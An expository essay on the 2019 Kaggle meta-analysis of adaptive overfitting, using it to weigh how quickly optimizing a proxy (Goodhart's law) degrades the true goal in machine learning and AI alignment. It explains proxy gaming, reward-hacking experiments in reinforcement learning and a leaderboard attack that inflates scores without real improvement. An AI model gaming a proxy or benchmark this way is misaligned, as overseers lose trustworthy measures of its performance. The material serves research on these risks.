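# The Kaggle overfitting study (Roelofs et al., 2019) as evidence about how fast Goodhart's law acts

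## Goodhart's law, test-set reuse and the argument that connects them

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) examined 120 machine-learning competitions on Kaggle. Contestants see one score during a competition and a second score, computed on separate test data, only after it ends. Although contestants had submitted thousands of entries and adjusted them to raise the visible score, the two scores mostly agreed, and the study found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

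This finding about a routine machine learning practice also bears on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people want it to measure once they optimize it. The law matters in AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that do what people intend. Nobody knows how to write down everything people care about, so designers have to give a system some measurable stand-in. *Goodhart's Law*, a reference entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes place, predicts that a generally good stand-in will break down if a powerful AI optimizes it. On Kaggle, a great many people optimized a stand-in and it held up, so perhaps the breakdown comes later, or is milder, than the law suggests.

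### Proxy and goal

The proxy is the score that someone optimizes, and the goal is what that score should stand for. Charles Goodhart originally observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once the authorities used them for control. The familiar wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, comes from Marilyn Strathern, according to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). A standard illustration, repeated on LessWrong, is the story of a Soviet factory whose superiors judged it by the number of shoes it made, so it made large numbers of tiny shoes.

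Several different things can go wrong under this one name. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, brought about by optimization, of the statistical relationship between goal and proxy, and they distinguish four kinds:

- Regressional: whoever selects for an imperfect proxy also selects for noise. The student with the top mark in a large class is probably able and probably also had a lucky day.
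- Extremal: at extreme values of the proxy the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge that works in ordinary weather may read too low in winds beyond its design tolerance.
- Causal: someone intervenes in a way that changes how the proxy and the goal relate. A teacher who alters the grades raises the grades and teaches nobody anything.
- Adversarial: other people, with aims of their own, exploit the proxy. In a story from colonial India that may not be true, people bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

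The regressional kind is the simplest, and a little algebra shows how mild it can be. Manheim and Garrabrant model the proxy M as the goal G plus normally distributed noise. Suppose that G is also normal, that both have mean zero, and that their variances are τ² for the goal and σ² for the noise. Then the expected goal, given a proxy value m, is

E[G | M = m] = m · τ² / (τ² + σ²).

If true quality and measurement error have equal variances, a candidate that scores 10 points above average is, on average, 5 points better than average, and one that scores 20 points above is 10 points better. The gap between proxy and goal doubles, but the goal keeps rising. Selecting for higher scores therefore still helps, though by less than the scores suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this divergence as unavoidable with any inexact metric.

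The strength of Goodhart's law depends on how the noise is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum, M = G + ξ, and derives only a very weak Goodhart's law when the discrepancy ξ is normally distributed. Under a power law, huge values are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. If ξ follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation between M and G turns negative among the top values of M. Two proxies could therefore look equally good in ordinary use but behave quite differently under hard selection, because ordinary use seldom reaches the tails.

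### Speed and destination

A graph of Goodhart's law plots two curves, one for the proxy and one for the goal, against optimization pressure, meaning how strongly a search selects for a high proxy score. This pressure can be measured in submissions or in bits of selection. Picking the best of 1,024 candidates is ten bits, because 1,024 is 2^10. The curves start together and both rise at first, because the easiest ways of raising the score are also real improvements. Past some point, the proxy keeps rising while the goal rises more slowly. The goal may then level off, and may later fall.

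Fast Goodharting happens when the goal stops improving, or gets worse, after only a little optimization of the proxy. Someone can accept that every imperfect proxy fails eventually and still deny that it fails early. A gap between proxy and goal isn't enough to show fast Goodharting, since in the normal model above the gap opens at once and the goal never stops rising.

Much of the alarm about AI concerns very strong optimization. Gordon Seidoh Worley, in *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* (2019), argues that few existing alignment methods would still work if optimization pressure grew without bound. The argument combines Goodhart's law with the optimizer's curse, the tendency for the option with the highest estimated value to turn out worse than estimated, because picking the highest estimate favours overestimates. A commenter objected that the optimizer, though disappointed,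 still does better on average than someone who chose less carefully. Another pointed out that the first superhuman systems might level off well short of unlimited optimization power, in which case mitigation would need to be good but not perfect. Worley replied to proposals for milder optimization that they weaken the bias without removing it.

No finding about Kaggle could settle what happens in the limit, but one could matter to a different part of the disagreement. Worley supposes that some researchers continue with methods Worley thinks doomed because they expect to approach superhuman AI slowly, with many chances to notice and correct a deviation from human values. A late bend in the curve would help their case. But the graph measures optimization pressure, not time. A system that tries a thousand variants in a minute applies as much pressure as a thousand equally well-aimed human attempts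 spread over a season, and people would have only that minute to notice a deviation.

An obvious remedy is to stop optimizing a proxy before further optimization starts to harm the true goal. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports experiments with a stopping rule for agents that learn from a proxy reward. The rule prevented the fall in the true reward in every case, but it was pessimistic and lost on average between 10 and 44 percent of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. Losses were smaller where the proxy was close to the goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that for general-purpose AI nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, that losing control of a capable system would be irreversible, and that there should therefore be a principled limit on how far anyone optimizes such systems. Evidence that the breaking point usually comes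 late would ease that worry somewhat, but it would not show where the point lies for any particular system.

### Holdouts, and two sources of error

A machine-learning model learns from training data, such as correctly labelled photographs. Its score on those photographs is a poor measure of its quality, because it can do well by memorizing them. Researchers therefore keep some data out of training, called the holdout or test set, and score the finished model on it to estimate how well the model will do on new cases.

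The estimate requires that the model not depend on the test set. Write L_S(f) for the average error of a model f on a test set S, and L_D(f) for its expected error on the source D that supplied the test cases. If nobody consulted S while building f, standard results guarantee that the two are probably close when S is large. In practice, people repeatedly score a model on S, change a setting, score it again and keep whichever version did better. Adaptive overfitting is overfitting caused by choosing models based on their earlier scores on the same test set. It shows up as a large difference L_D(f) − L_S(f), which Roelofs and colleagues call the adaptivity gap.

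This can happen without cheating. If a hundred people answer a hundred true-or-false questions by tossing coins, the best of them will typically get a little over 60 right, then about 50 on the next hundred questions. A contestant who can see which of many guesses scored well, and who builds the next guess from those, can widen the gap between score and ability a good deal further.

The coin-tosser's surplus is an example of a sampling gap, a difference between proxy and goal that exists only because someone computed the proxy on a finite sample. It would nearly disappear if the test had a million questions. A specification gap would remain even with unlimited data, because the proxy measures the wrong thing. The inspectors in the Soviet story could have counted every shoe in the country without error, and the tiny shoes would have been just as useless. *Take Goodhart Seriously* makes a similar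 distinction between estimation error and misspecification.

Benchmarks usually have both gaps. A test set of photographs from one hospital is a finite sample, and it also stands in for patients elsewhere who may look different. *Why machines will still not rule the world* emphasizes the second gap, arguing that a high score on a fixed benchmark cannot, by construction, show how a model will do once the distribution of cases shifts. Kaggle's format separates the two gaps fairly cleanly. Competitors see a public score during the contest and a private score at the end. In most of the competitions, the same formula produces both scores from an i.i.d. split, meaning that both sets of test cases are random draws from the same source. Overfitting to the public sample would therefore make the two scores diverge, while a bad formula or an unrepresentative source would affect both alike.

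### The argument

Papers that cite the Kaggle study by name tend to use it as evidence about test sets. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites its finding of little overfitting despite repeated evaluation, and adds that its own subject, the automated tuning of a model's settings, is a different case. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), on AI agents that do machine-learning research, cites the study as evidence that heavily reused benchmarks often stay useful longer than worst-case theory suggests.

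One of the study's seven authors has come closer to a conclusion about Goodhart's law. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) grants that the law is a reason not to put competitive pressure on a statistical measurement. In an essay under the same title, Hardt contrasts this with the record of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that supported steady improvement for nearly a decade under intense competition. "Benchmarks are the mistake that made machine learning," Hardt writes. Hardt specifies that the ranking of models carried over from one dataset to another but their absolute scores did not. Hardt also thinks the field escaped the consequences of its habits largely by luck, and may not do so again now that models train on much of the internet, where the test material may have been included.

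The broader argument runs as follows. It is a reconstruction, and its wording belongs to no particular author.

1. Reusing a test set to choose among models is optimization against a proxy.
2. Kaggle contestants applied a lot of this optimization, under competitive incentives.
3. The goal kept pace with the proxy.
4. Other cases of optimization against a proxy resemble this one.
5. So Goodharting need not be fast.

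Premise 1 is the easiest to grant. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) describes the same mechanism: when the test tasks are limited in number and never change, a long enough search can turn up versions that score better on those tasks but do no better, or even worse, on others. The paper treats this as a specific instance of the general problem with proxies, and *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* also counts overfitting as an instance of the law. But overfitting is only one instance, since the coin-tossing contestants illustrate the regressional kind and nothing in their case corresponds to the cobra breeders.

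On premise 2, the incentives were there. *Performance Manipulation* (2026), a study of contests in which entrants use AI, observes that prizes for performance on a static dataset push contestants to tune aggressively and submit many times in search of the highest-scoring configuration. The same paper complicates premise 3, because a contest's host often wants a model that will generalize to future problems, and the private score is only a proxy for that. If "the goal kept pace" is true, it is true of a particular goal, performance on fresh cases from the same source under the same formula.

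Premise 4 matters most, although the conclusion as worded doesn't strictly need it, because a single case of slow Goodharting is enough to show that Goodharting isn't always fast. That is worth knowing, but few people ever claimed otherwise. Any conclusion about powerful AI systems does need premise 4, and the resemblance it asserts already looks doubtful in some related cases. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* tested methods that automatically improve the software around an AI agent, first on one set of tasks and then with new tasks added. One of the methods, GEPA, made strong gains on the first set that carried over weakly or even negatively to the new tasks. The paper also cites earlier work in which language models trained to follow a small set of checkable instructions did poorly on instructions they had not seen before.

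Premises 2 and 3 depend on what the study measured, which is described next. Premise 4 could fail in two ways. If the submissions did little harm because of how human contestants work, a stronger or more single-minded optimizer may do more. And if the proxy in another case has a specification gap, close agreement between public and private scores is not evidence that the gap is small.

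## What the Kaggle study measured and found

The Kaggle study, which Hardt co-authored, mostly did not find overfitting from test-set reuse. Five years earlier, *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), by Hardt and five co-authors, had called Kaggle's competitions clear evidence that such reuse leads to overfitting. It pointed to Kaggle's blog and user forums, where people often discussed the problem.

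### Public and private scores

The host of a Kaggle competition supplies labelled training data and a set of test cases. Kaggle divides the test cases into public and private parts, then shuffles them and releases them all without labels. Contestants aren't supposed to know which part a case belongs to, so they submit predictions for every case. Kaggle scores each submission on both parts. The private scores stay hidden until the competition ends, and they decide the winner.

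Contestants can adapt their models to the public cases, deliberately or not, but they get no feedback from the private ones, so the private score is a reasonable stand-in for performance on new data. Roelofs and colleagues estimate the adaptivity gap, L_D(f) − L_S(f), as private error minus public error, or equivalently as public accuracy minus private accuracy. A model that gets 82 percent of the public cases right and 79 percent of the private ones has a gap of 3 points. A positive gap is a possible sign of overfitting, but it can also arise by chance because one random sample can be easier than another. Chance can push the gap in either direction, whereas adaptation to the public cases pushes it up.

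The method assumes that contestants did not also overfit to the private cases. Contestants had those cases without the labels, and some techniques learn from unlabelled data. If a contestant used one to fit a model to both the public and private cases, the gap would understate the overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and assume that it was not widespread enough to matter much.

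### The 120 competitions

Kaggle had hosted 1,461 competitions when the study appeared, and it publishes a dataset about them. Roelofs and colleagues took classification competitions, in which a model assigns cases to categories, and kept those with at least 1,000 submissions before the deadline. They also required a scoring metric that at least ten competitions used. That left five groups:

- 34 competitions used accuracy, the share of cases a model gets right.
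- 40 used AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one.
- 17 used MAP@K, which grades a ranked list of suggestions, such as the advertisements a person is most likely to click.
- 15 used log loss, which grades predicted probabilities and heavily penalizes confident mistakes.
- 14 used a version of log loss for more than two categories.

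The busiest competition, Home Credit Default Risk, received 132,097 submissions. Choosing the best of that many independent submissions would amount to about 17 bits of selection. Similarity between real submissions weakens the selection, but contestants also learn from each score, which makes it stronger.

### Three tests of the accuracy competitions

The most detailed analysis concerns accuracy, and Roelofs and colleagues illustrate it with the four accuracy competitions that drew the most submissions.

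| Competition | Submissions | Public cases | Private cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can we predict voting outcomes? (no. 5275) | 35,247 | 696 | 696 |
| Allstate Purchase Prediction Challenge (no. 3788) | 24,532 | 59,657 | 139,199 |
| TensorFlow Speech Recognition Challenge (no. 7634) | 24,263 | 3,171 | 155,365 |
| Cdiscount's Image Classification Challenge (no. 7115) | 5,859 | 530,455 | 1,237,727 |

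For the voting competition, the study's main text gives about 249,000 cases in each part, while the appendix gives 696. The appendix is almost certainly right, because the contestants were predicting the party of a few thousand polling-app users, and public scores such as 0.60345 and 0.64368 correspond to 420 and 448 correct answers out of 696.

Roelofs and colleagues plotted each submission's public accuracy on the horizontal axis and its private accuracy on the vertical. If nobody overfitted and the test sets are large, the points should lie close to the diagonal. If contestants had run out of real improvements and kept fitting the public cases, later points would move right without moving up. Fast Goodharting would produce this plateau, but none of the four plots had one. A straight line fitted to the points lay close to the diagonal in all four, and in 33 of the 34 accuracy competitions.

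This is a coarse test because submissions to a single competition can range from hopeless to excellent, and nobody would notice a one-point overstatement on a plot that wide. But it would have revealed a collapse, which someone who expects Goodhart's law to act fast should have predicted.

Overfitting should be worst among the submissions with the highest public scores, so Roelofs and colleagues plotted the top 10 percent separately. In the voting and Cdiscount competitions, these submissions still fell along the diagonal, where public and private scores are equal. In the speech competition, their private scores were slightly higher than their public ones, the opposite of what overfitting would produce. In the Allstate competition, their public scores were about 1 point higher than their private ones. Selecting submissions for high public scores is likely to produce some overstatement (regressional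 Goodhart) even if nobody adapted their models to the public leaderboard.

Roelofs and colleagues compared each submission with a null model that assumes no overfitting, to see how large a gap chance could produce. The model keeps the submission's total number of mistakes on the test set fixed and divides the test cases at random into two parts of the real sizes. The mistakes fall a little unevenly between the parts, which creates a gap. The p-value is the probability that such a division gives a gap at least as large as the one observed.

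The Allstate competition shows how this works. If a is the submission's accuracy on the whole test set, the typical size of a chance gap, its standard error, is

√[ a(1 − a) · (1/n_public + 1/n_private) ].

Accuracy among the top submissions was about 55 percent, so the standard error is √[0.55 · 0.45 · (1/59,657 + 1/139,199)], or about 0.24 points. A gap of 1 point is about four standard errors. A random division would produce a gap that large roughly once in 25,000 tries, so luck is a poor explanation. But the gap is small. Someone who trusted the public score would expect about 55 correct answers in a hundred and get about 54.

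If the null model were true, the p-values in a competition would be spread evenly between 0 and 1. They roughly were in the voting competition, and for each team's first submission in the speech and Cdiscount competitions. Most of the other groups had too many small p-values, meaning more large gaps than chance would produce. The top 10 percent had the smallest p-values, followed by all submissions, then first submissions. Gradual adaptation to the public cases would produce this order, since a team makes its first submission before it gets any feedback.

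Roelofs and colleagues give two reasons for caution about these p-values. First, under the null model, each submission gets its own random division of the test set, but in a real competition all submissions share one. Many contestants probably used the same standard software, so their models make similar mistakes, and one unlucky division can give a whole cluster of submissions the same small p-value. Second, with very large test sets, even a trivial gap is statistically significant. Both points are fair, but a gap of four standard errors is still unlikely to occur by chance. In the Allstate competition, either contestants adapted slightly to the public cases or the two parts were not quite random draws from the same source.

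The voting competition fits the null model best, but the test is also weakest there. With 696 cases in each part and accuracies a little above 60 percent, the standard error of the gap between the parts is about 2.6 points, so a gap would have to exceed 5 points to be distinguishable from chance. Roelofs and colleagues regard evenly spread p-values as strong evidence that a competition is free of overfitting, but for a test set this small, they are better evidence that any overfitting was not large. That is still informative, because this competition had the most submissions of the four and by far the fewest test cases.

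### The outliers

Roelofs and colleagues also averaged the gap over all submissions in each accuracy competition. Most of the averages lie between −2 and +2 points and are spread roughly evenly around zero. Five competitions have larger average gaps, and the researchers set them aside.

| Competition | Submissions | Public cases | Private cases | Reason for setting it aside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
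| TAU Robot Surface Detection | 1,574 | 852 | 853 | The organizers put different stretches of a time series in each part |
| DecMeg2014, decoding brain recordings | 4,507 | 1,745 | 2,313 | The test data came from only 7 people, and the organizers split it by person |
| 2019 1st ML month with KaKR | 3,307 | 209 | 209 | Small test set |
| Prediction Reviews Sentiment Analysis (Light) | 3,528 | 400 | 100 | Small test set |
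| PadhAI: Text - Non Text Classification Level 2 | 1,185 | 90 | 210 | Small test set |

Luck could easily explain gaps of a few points in the three competitions with small test sets. At an accuracy of 80 percent, for instance, the standard error would be about 4 to 5 points in each. Averaging over thousands of submissions doesn't remove this noise, because all of them were scored on the same division of the test set. Roelofs and colleagues add that the gap shrank among the very best submissions, where adaptation should have been greatest, and conclude that these competitions are not examples of adaptive overfitting.

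Roelofs and colleagues are less firm in the appendix. They list small test sets and uneven splits as possible causes of overfitting, and write that in some cases competitors were able to exploit the difference between the public and private parts of the test set. A small test set makes the gap between public and private scores noisier, but it also makes overfitting easier, partly because contestants can more easily work out which cases are public. It would be reasonable to treat these competitions as unclear cases, and to limit the finding of little overfitting to competitions with larger test sets and random splits.

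Roelofs and colleagues compared the gaps between public and private accuracy with test-set sizes in the 32 accuracy competitions where they knew the size. They suggest at least 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting, but add that a reliable recommendation would need a broader investigation. If 10,000 cases are split evenly between the public and private test sets and accuracy is 80 percent, the standard error of the gap is 0.8 percentage points.

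Almost all the large gaps came from in-class competitions, not Kaggle's featured ones, most of which offer prize money. If stronger incentives led to more overfitting, the featured competitions should have had the larger gaps. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that in-class competitions may have less quality control and smaller test sets, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of incentives, but it does suggest that the size and construction of the test set mattered more than how much contestants wanted to win.

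### The other 86 competitions

The evidence is weaker for the other four metrics, which account for almost three quarters of the competitions. Kaggle's dataset contains only the overall public and private scores of each submission. Those are enough to compare accuracy results with chance, because an overall score and the size of the test set give the number of mistakes. The same comparison for AUC or log loss would need the individual predictions, so Roelofs and colleagues judged these competitions mainly by looking at the plots.

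Many of the plots resemble those for accuracy, with points close to the diagonal. The top 10 percent vary more, and these data don't show how much of that variation is noise. The competitions plotted here include the most heavily contested ones, among them two scored by AUC, Home Credit Default Risk and Santander Customer Satisfaction, which had 93,584 submissions. Neither is an outlier, which is encouraging evidence about strong optimization pressure, but no significance test supports it.

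Roelofs and colleagues list 14 outliers in this group and give a possible reason for each. In a competition on mapping connections between neurons, the organizers supplied the public and private test cases in separate files, so everyone could tell them apart. In a cancer treatment competition, a team found the test data and its labels on a public website, and the organizers had to add a second stage with a new test set. In a competition about Stack Overflow questions, every test case counted as private and the two leaderboards were identical, so there was nothing to compare.

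These explanations are plausible, but the researchers looked for them after seeing an odd plot. They could have missed a similar flaw in a competition whose plot looked normal. Together with the five accuracy competitions, the outliers make up 19 of the 120 competitions, or about one in six.

### Reviewers' objections and the study's limits

The reviewers at NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the study, all thought well of it. They saw a version that covered 112 competitions. One proposed a more precise conclusion, that the p-values are strong evidence of overfitting and the plots indicate that it is mild. The published paper comes close to this when it reports mild overfitting in some competitions, but its conclusion is still that there are "little to no signs of adaptive overfitting".

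The reviewer's version fits the Allstate numbers better. It also doesn't weaken the argument that Goodharting can be slow, because private scores still rise with public ones in the plots.

The same reviewer asked whether submissions kept their ranks when the private scores came out. Roelofs and colleagues chose not to study rank changes, which Kaggle users call "shake-up", because when many contestants have nearly equal scores, a little noise can move someone many places without any overfitting. They did compare their results with an existing analysis of shake-up, and the two generally agreed about which competitions had problems. Leaving out rank changes was sensible for measuring overfitting, but it means the study is of little use to a company that cares about ranks because it wants to hire the best team on a leaderboard.

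Another reviewer regretted the restriction to classification. Kaggle also hosts many regression competitions, where models predict a quantity such as a price, and Roelofs and colleagues leave open whether overfitting is more common there. They would need individual predictions to deal with submissions whose scores are wildly off. They also leave open whether other competition platforms would give the same result. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, a later paper on automated tuning of model settings, is only partly reassuring. It reports some overtuning, a related form of overfitting, in about 40 percent of runs.

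Roelofs and colleagues even question whether limits on test-set reuse make machine learning more reliable. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes tuning settings on the test set as common practice.

The third reviewer's objection is the most relevant to the wider argument. Several competitions were outliers because their public and private test data were not random draws from the same source, and the reviewer pointed out that people often use machine learning on data that differ in this way. In the brain-recording competition, the organizers split the test data by person. A decoder for brain recordings is meant to work on new people, so a split by person measures the right thing, and a random split would have made the models look better than they were. The reviewer added that, in their experience, adaptive overfitting is especially troublesome when the data are nearly,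 but not quite, i.i.d.

Roelofs and colleagues had a good reason to exclude these cases: their method can't tell whether a gap between the scores comes from adaptation, from the difference between the two parts, or from both. But because of the exclusion, the study supports premise 3 of the argument, that the goal kept pace with the proxy, mainly for competitions in which the proxy was a random sample of the goal.

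The researchers suggest that distribution shift, a difference between the data used to test a model and the data it is later used on, may be a more pressing problem than test-set reuse. In *Measuring Generalization and Overfitting in Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis that includes the Kaggle work, Roelofs goes further and names distribution shift, rather than overfitting, as the true concern.

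## Why so many submissions did so little harm, and when they do more

Given the number of submissions, the close agreement between public and private scores on Kaggle looks more surprising than it is. People can score very many models on one test set before chance makes the results very misleading, provided they did not use earlier scores to choose the models. Kaggle contestants do see earlier scores, and in theory using them can quickly make a test set unreliable. Both points concern only the sampling gap, which is the difference between a model's score on the test set and its expected score on new data from the same source.

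### The limit for models fixed in advance

Suppose someone writes down k models before seeing any scores, then tests them all on n cases. For a single model, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the test error L_S differs from the true error L_D by more than ε. That probability is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). The probability that at least one of the k models strays that far is at most k times as large, as Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, note. Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

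ε = √[ ln(2k/δ) / (2n) ].

With probability at least 1 − δ, every model's test error is within ε of its true error. The number of models matters little because ε depends on that number only through a logarithm. With δ = 0.05, going from a thousand models to a million increases ε by less than 30 percent.

The guarantee fails once a contestant sees each score before choosing the next model. A test set of n cases can return n + 1 different scores. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) point out in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that k rounds of feedback could therefore lead to as many as (n + 1)^(k−1) different models. A guarantee has to cover all of them, and the logarithm of that number is roughly proportional to k, so the worst-case error grows like √(k/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

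| Case | Submissions (k) | Public cases (n) | Limit if fixed in advance | √(k/n), before constants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voting competition, test-set size from the study's main text | 35,247 | 249,344 | 0.5 points | 38 points |
| Voting competition, test-set size from the appendix | 35,247 | 696 | 10 points | over 100 points |
| Allstate competition | 24,532 | 59,657 | 1.1 points | 64 points |
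| A thousand submissions to a very small test set | 1,000 | 90 | 24 points | over 100 points |

The voting competition's test set almost certainly had 696 cases, not 249,344, which makes its result more informative. With 249,344 cases, theory would predict that public and private scores agree to within half a point for models fixed in advance, so close agreement would be unremarkable unless contestants had adapted a great deal. With 696 cases, theory predicts agreement only to within 10 points, and the contestants' scores agreed more closely than that.

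In the Allstate competition, the top submissions had a gap of about 1 point, which is within the limit for models fixed in advance. Contestants may still have adapted to the public cases, since few fixed models would come near that limit. But the gap is far smaller than adaptation could produce in the worst case.

### An attack that aims at the score alone

Blum and Hardt show that a contestant who knows nothing about the task can use k submissions to inflate their score on a test set of n cases by an amount on the order of √(k/n). In a competition with yes-or-no labels, the contestant submits k lists of random labels and keeps the lists that score at least 50 percent. The final submission gives each test case the label that most of the kept lists gave it.

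On 4,000 public cases, a random list gets 50 percent right, give or take about 0.8 points. A list that scores 50.6 percent has slightly more right labels than wrong ones, though the attacker can't tell which are right. The majority vote combines hundreds of these slight advantages, while the random errors partly cancel. By a rough calculation, the final submission from 1,000 random lists would score about 61 percent on the public cases, and the 11 points above chance would all be overfitting. For 1,000 models fixed in advance, the limit is 3.6 points.

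Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 determined the public score. The public score rose steadily with more submissions, but the final submission did no better than coin-tossing on the other 8,000 labels. The attacker doesn't need to know which cases are public, and Kaggle's practice of rounding scores to five decimal places doesn't prevent the attack. This is an extreme case of fast Goodharting, because the proxy rises from the start while the goal never improves.

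The attack also weakens premise 2, that Kaggle contestants applied a lot of optimization. By the same rough calculation, an attacker could have used 35,247 random lists to get an almost perfect public score on the voting competition's 696 cases. The contestants scored a little above 60 percent. They were under strong pressure to win, but they can have put very little effort into extracting the public labels.

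Contestants had little reason to fit the public cases, because the private score decides the prize. Kaggle also limits how often each team can submit, and each team learns mainly from its own scores. In Kaggle's Photo Quality competition, which Blum and Hardt examined, 200 teams made 1,830 submissions, or about nine each. The total is a fair count of the candidates from which a winner emerged, but it greatly overstates how much feedback any one team could exploit.

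### Why people stay far from the worst case

Even a contestant who submits often may use the scores harmlessly. Blum and Hardt suggest that many people only check whether their latest model is clearly better than their previous best. A score can clearly improve only so many times before it reaches its limit, so this habit reveals little about the test data. Their proposed leaderboard, the Ladder, enforces the habit by showing a new score only when it beats the previous best by a margin. Even if a contestant tries to overfit, the Ladder's error grows at most with the logarithm of the number of submissions.

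Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, model two other habits. One kind of analyst gives more weight to recent results and gradually forgets old ones. The other anchors on early results and responds less and less to new ones. If the forgetting or anchoring is strong enough, the error again grows only logarithmically with the number of queries. Blum and Hardt's attacker has neither habit, since its majority vote gives the first score as much weight as the last. The theorems are about idealized analysts, and they show only that some way of returning scores, not necessarily Kaggle's, keeps the error this low. They also apply to some standard optimization methods, including gradient descent in various settings, because these fit the same definitions.

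Another explanation is that people build similar models. Mania and colleagues compared 66 models on ImageNet. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85 percent of the images, compared with 62 percent if their mistakes were independent. If one model gets a lucky score on a test set, similar models do too, so testing a thousand of them gives far fewer than a thousand independent chances of a misleading score. By the standard calculation, ImageNet's 50,000 test images are enough to evaluate about 257,000 models to within 1 percentage point. Taking similarity into account raises that number about fourfold.

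That benefit is smaller than it sounds, again because k is inside a logarithm. Similarity could help much more in the adaptive case, but only if all the models an analyst *might* have submitted are similar enough, and comparing the models people did build can't show whether they are.

Overfitting is also harder when there are more possible answers. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proves that the number of queries an attacker needs for a given amount of overfitting grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. The paper also tests attacks on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, starting from the predictions of a good model. The best attack gained about 3 points from 5,000 queries, while √(k/n) would be 32 points. The number of classes can't explain the result of the voting competition, where contestants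 chose between two parties.

Of these explanations, only the number of classes protects a test set no matter who is searching. The others depend on the searcher's habits, so they are less reassuring about an optimizer that remembers every score and will try models nobody would think to build.

### Fresh test sets and later competitions

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues looked for damage from test set reuse in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They collected new test images for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, following the original procedures as closely as they could. The accuracy of many models dropped by around 10 percent, but gains on the old test sets carried over as larger gains on the new ones. If researchers had been overfitting to the old test images, the later models should have lost some of their lead. Recht and colleagues conclude that accuracy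 dropped because the new images were probably slightly harder and the models couldn't cope with the change.

The replication extends the Kaggle result to benchmarks that researchers had used for years, but it isn't a much harder test of premise 2. Feldman and colleagues estimate that researchers had probably made thousands of queries to ImageNet's test set. That is a small number for a test set of 50,000 images, unless someone uses the answers to those queries as Blum and Hardt's attacker does.

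*Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025), a review of 15 years of Kaggle competitions, gives more attention to the failures. It reports that public and private scores typically differ by 5 to 10 percent of the range of public scores. That figure isn't comparable with the gaps in the 2019 study, because it doesn't distinguish private scores that are better than the public ones from those that are worse, and because a few very bad submissions can widen the range and so shrink the percentage.

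The competitions with the largest gaps are more informative. In a brain tumour competition with only about 310 samples, scores were nearly indistinguishable from random guessing. In the Optiver competition, contestants predicted stock prices, and private scores came from real market data after submissions closed. Public scores became nearly perfect, while private scores improved only gradually.

In M5, a competition to forecast Walmart's sales, many top teams multiplied their forecasts by a factor such as 1.02 or 1.05. This improved their public scores, and sales had risen every June in earlier years. In June 2016, sales didn't rise as expected. Some teams in the public top 100 fell far down the ranking, and some teams that had avoided the multipliers rose by 1,000 to 5,000 places. These changes can't be attributed to sampling alone, because the private data came from a different period.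 But they are good evidence that contestants will tune to the public score when they find an easy way to do it.

People who run Kaggle have seen the same behaviour elsewhere. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) write that the lack of overfitting in the 2019 study deeply surprised them. They consider leakage, in which the data accidentally reveal the answers, a more important problem. In a competition to detect signals from extraterrestrials, for example, the files' timestamps revealed which files contained a signal. A leak like that can raise public and private scores together, so some of the hardest optimization on Kaggle may have gone into exploiting leaks that a comparison of the two scores can't detect.

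The number of submissions per test case indicates the risk of overfitting better than the total number of submissions. Allstate had 0.4 submissions per public case and the voting competition had 51. ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI, had about 100. Its organizers had used the same 100 private tasks in four competitions and returned about 10,000 scores, which *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) calls a significant overfitting risk. Even for models fixed in advance, the limit on the error in a score would be 25 points. These figures are a reason for worry but don't measure harm. In response to the risk, the organizers gave the next version, described in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), one set of 120 tasks for scores during a competition and another 120 for the final result.

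### Automated search

Software can focus its search more narrowly on the score than people do. *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, by Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn, compared random search with Bayesian optimization, which uses all the scores so far to predict which model settings to try next. The study used 64 datasets, gave each method 250 tries per run, and repeated every run 100 times. On the larger datasets, the methods chose among settings by their scores on 500 validation cases, which serve the same purpose as Kaggle's public cases.

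Random search overfits only because the setting with the best validation score was probably lucky. Bayesian optimization can also steer later tries towards settings that happen to suit the validation cases. Schröder and colleagues tested for this adaptive overfitting by checking whether the gap between validation and test scores grew from one try to the next. They found signs of it on 41 of 48 classification datasets, including 25 of the 29 with two classes, but on only 3 of 16 regression datasets. The regression result is mildly reassuring about the regression competitions that Roelofs and colleagues left out.

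The effects were modest. The validation score of the chosen settings was too high by an average of 3.3 points on two-class datasets and 2.9 points on the others, with a median of 2.3 points for both. Much of this came from picking the highest of many noisy scores, which favors settings that scored well by luck. On a census dataset that the researchers examined closely, the chosen settings' score was 2.2 points too high, while the settings proposed in the last rounds scored about 0.8 points too high on average. On that dataset, the validation score also kept rising after the test score had stopped improving, a plateau that the Kaggle plots lacked. Bayesian optimization still found better models than random search did.

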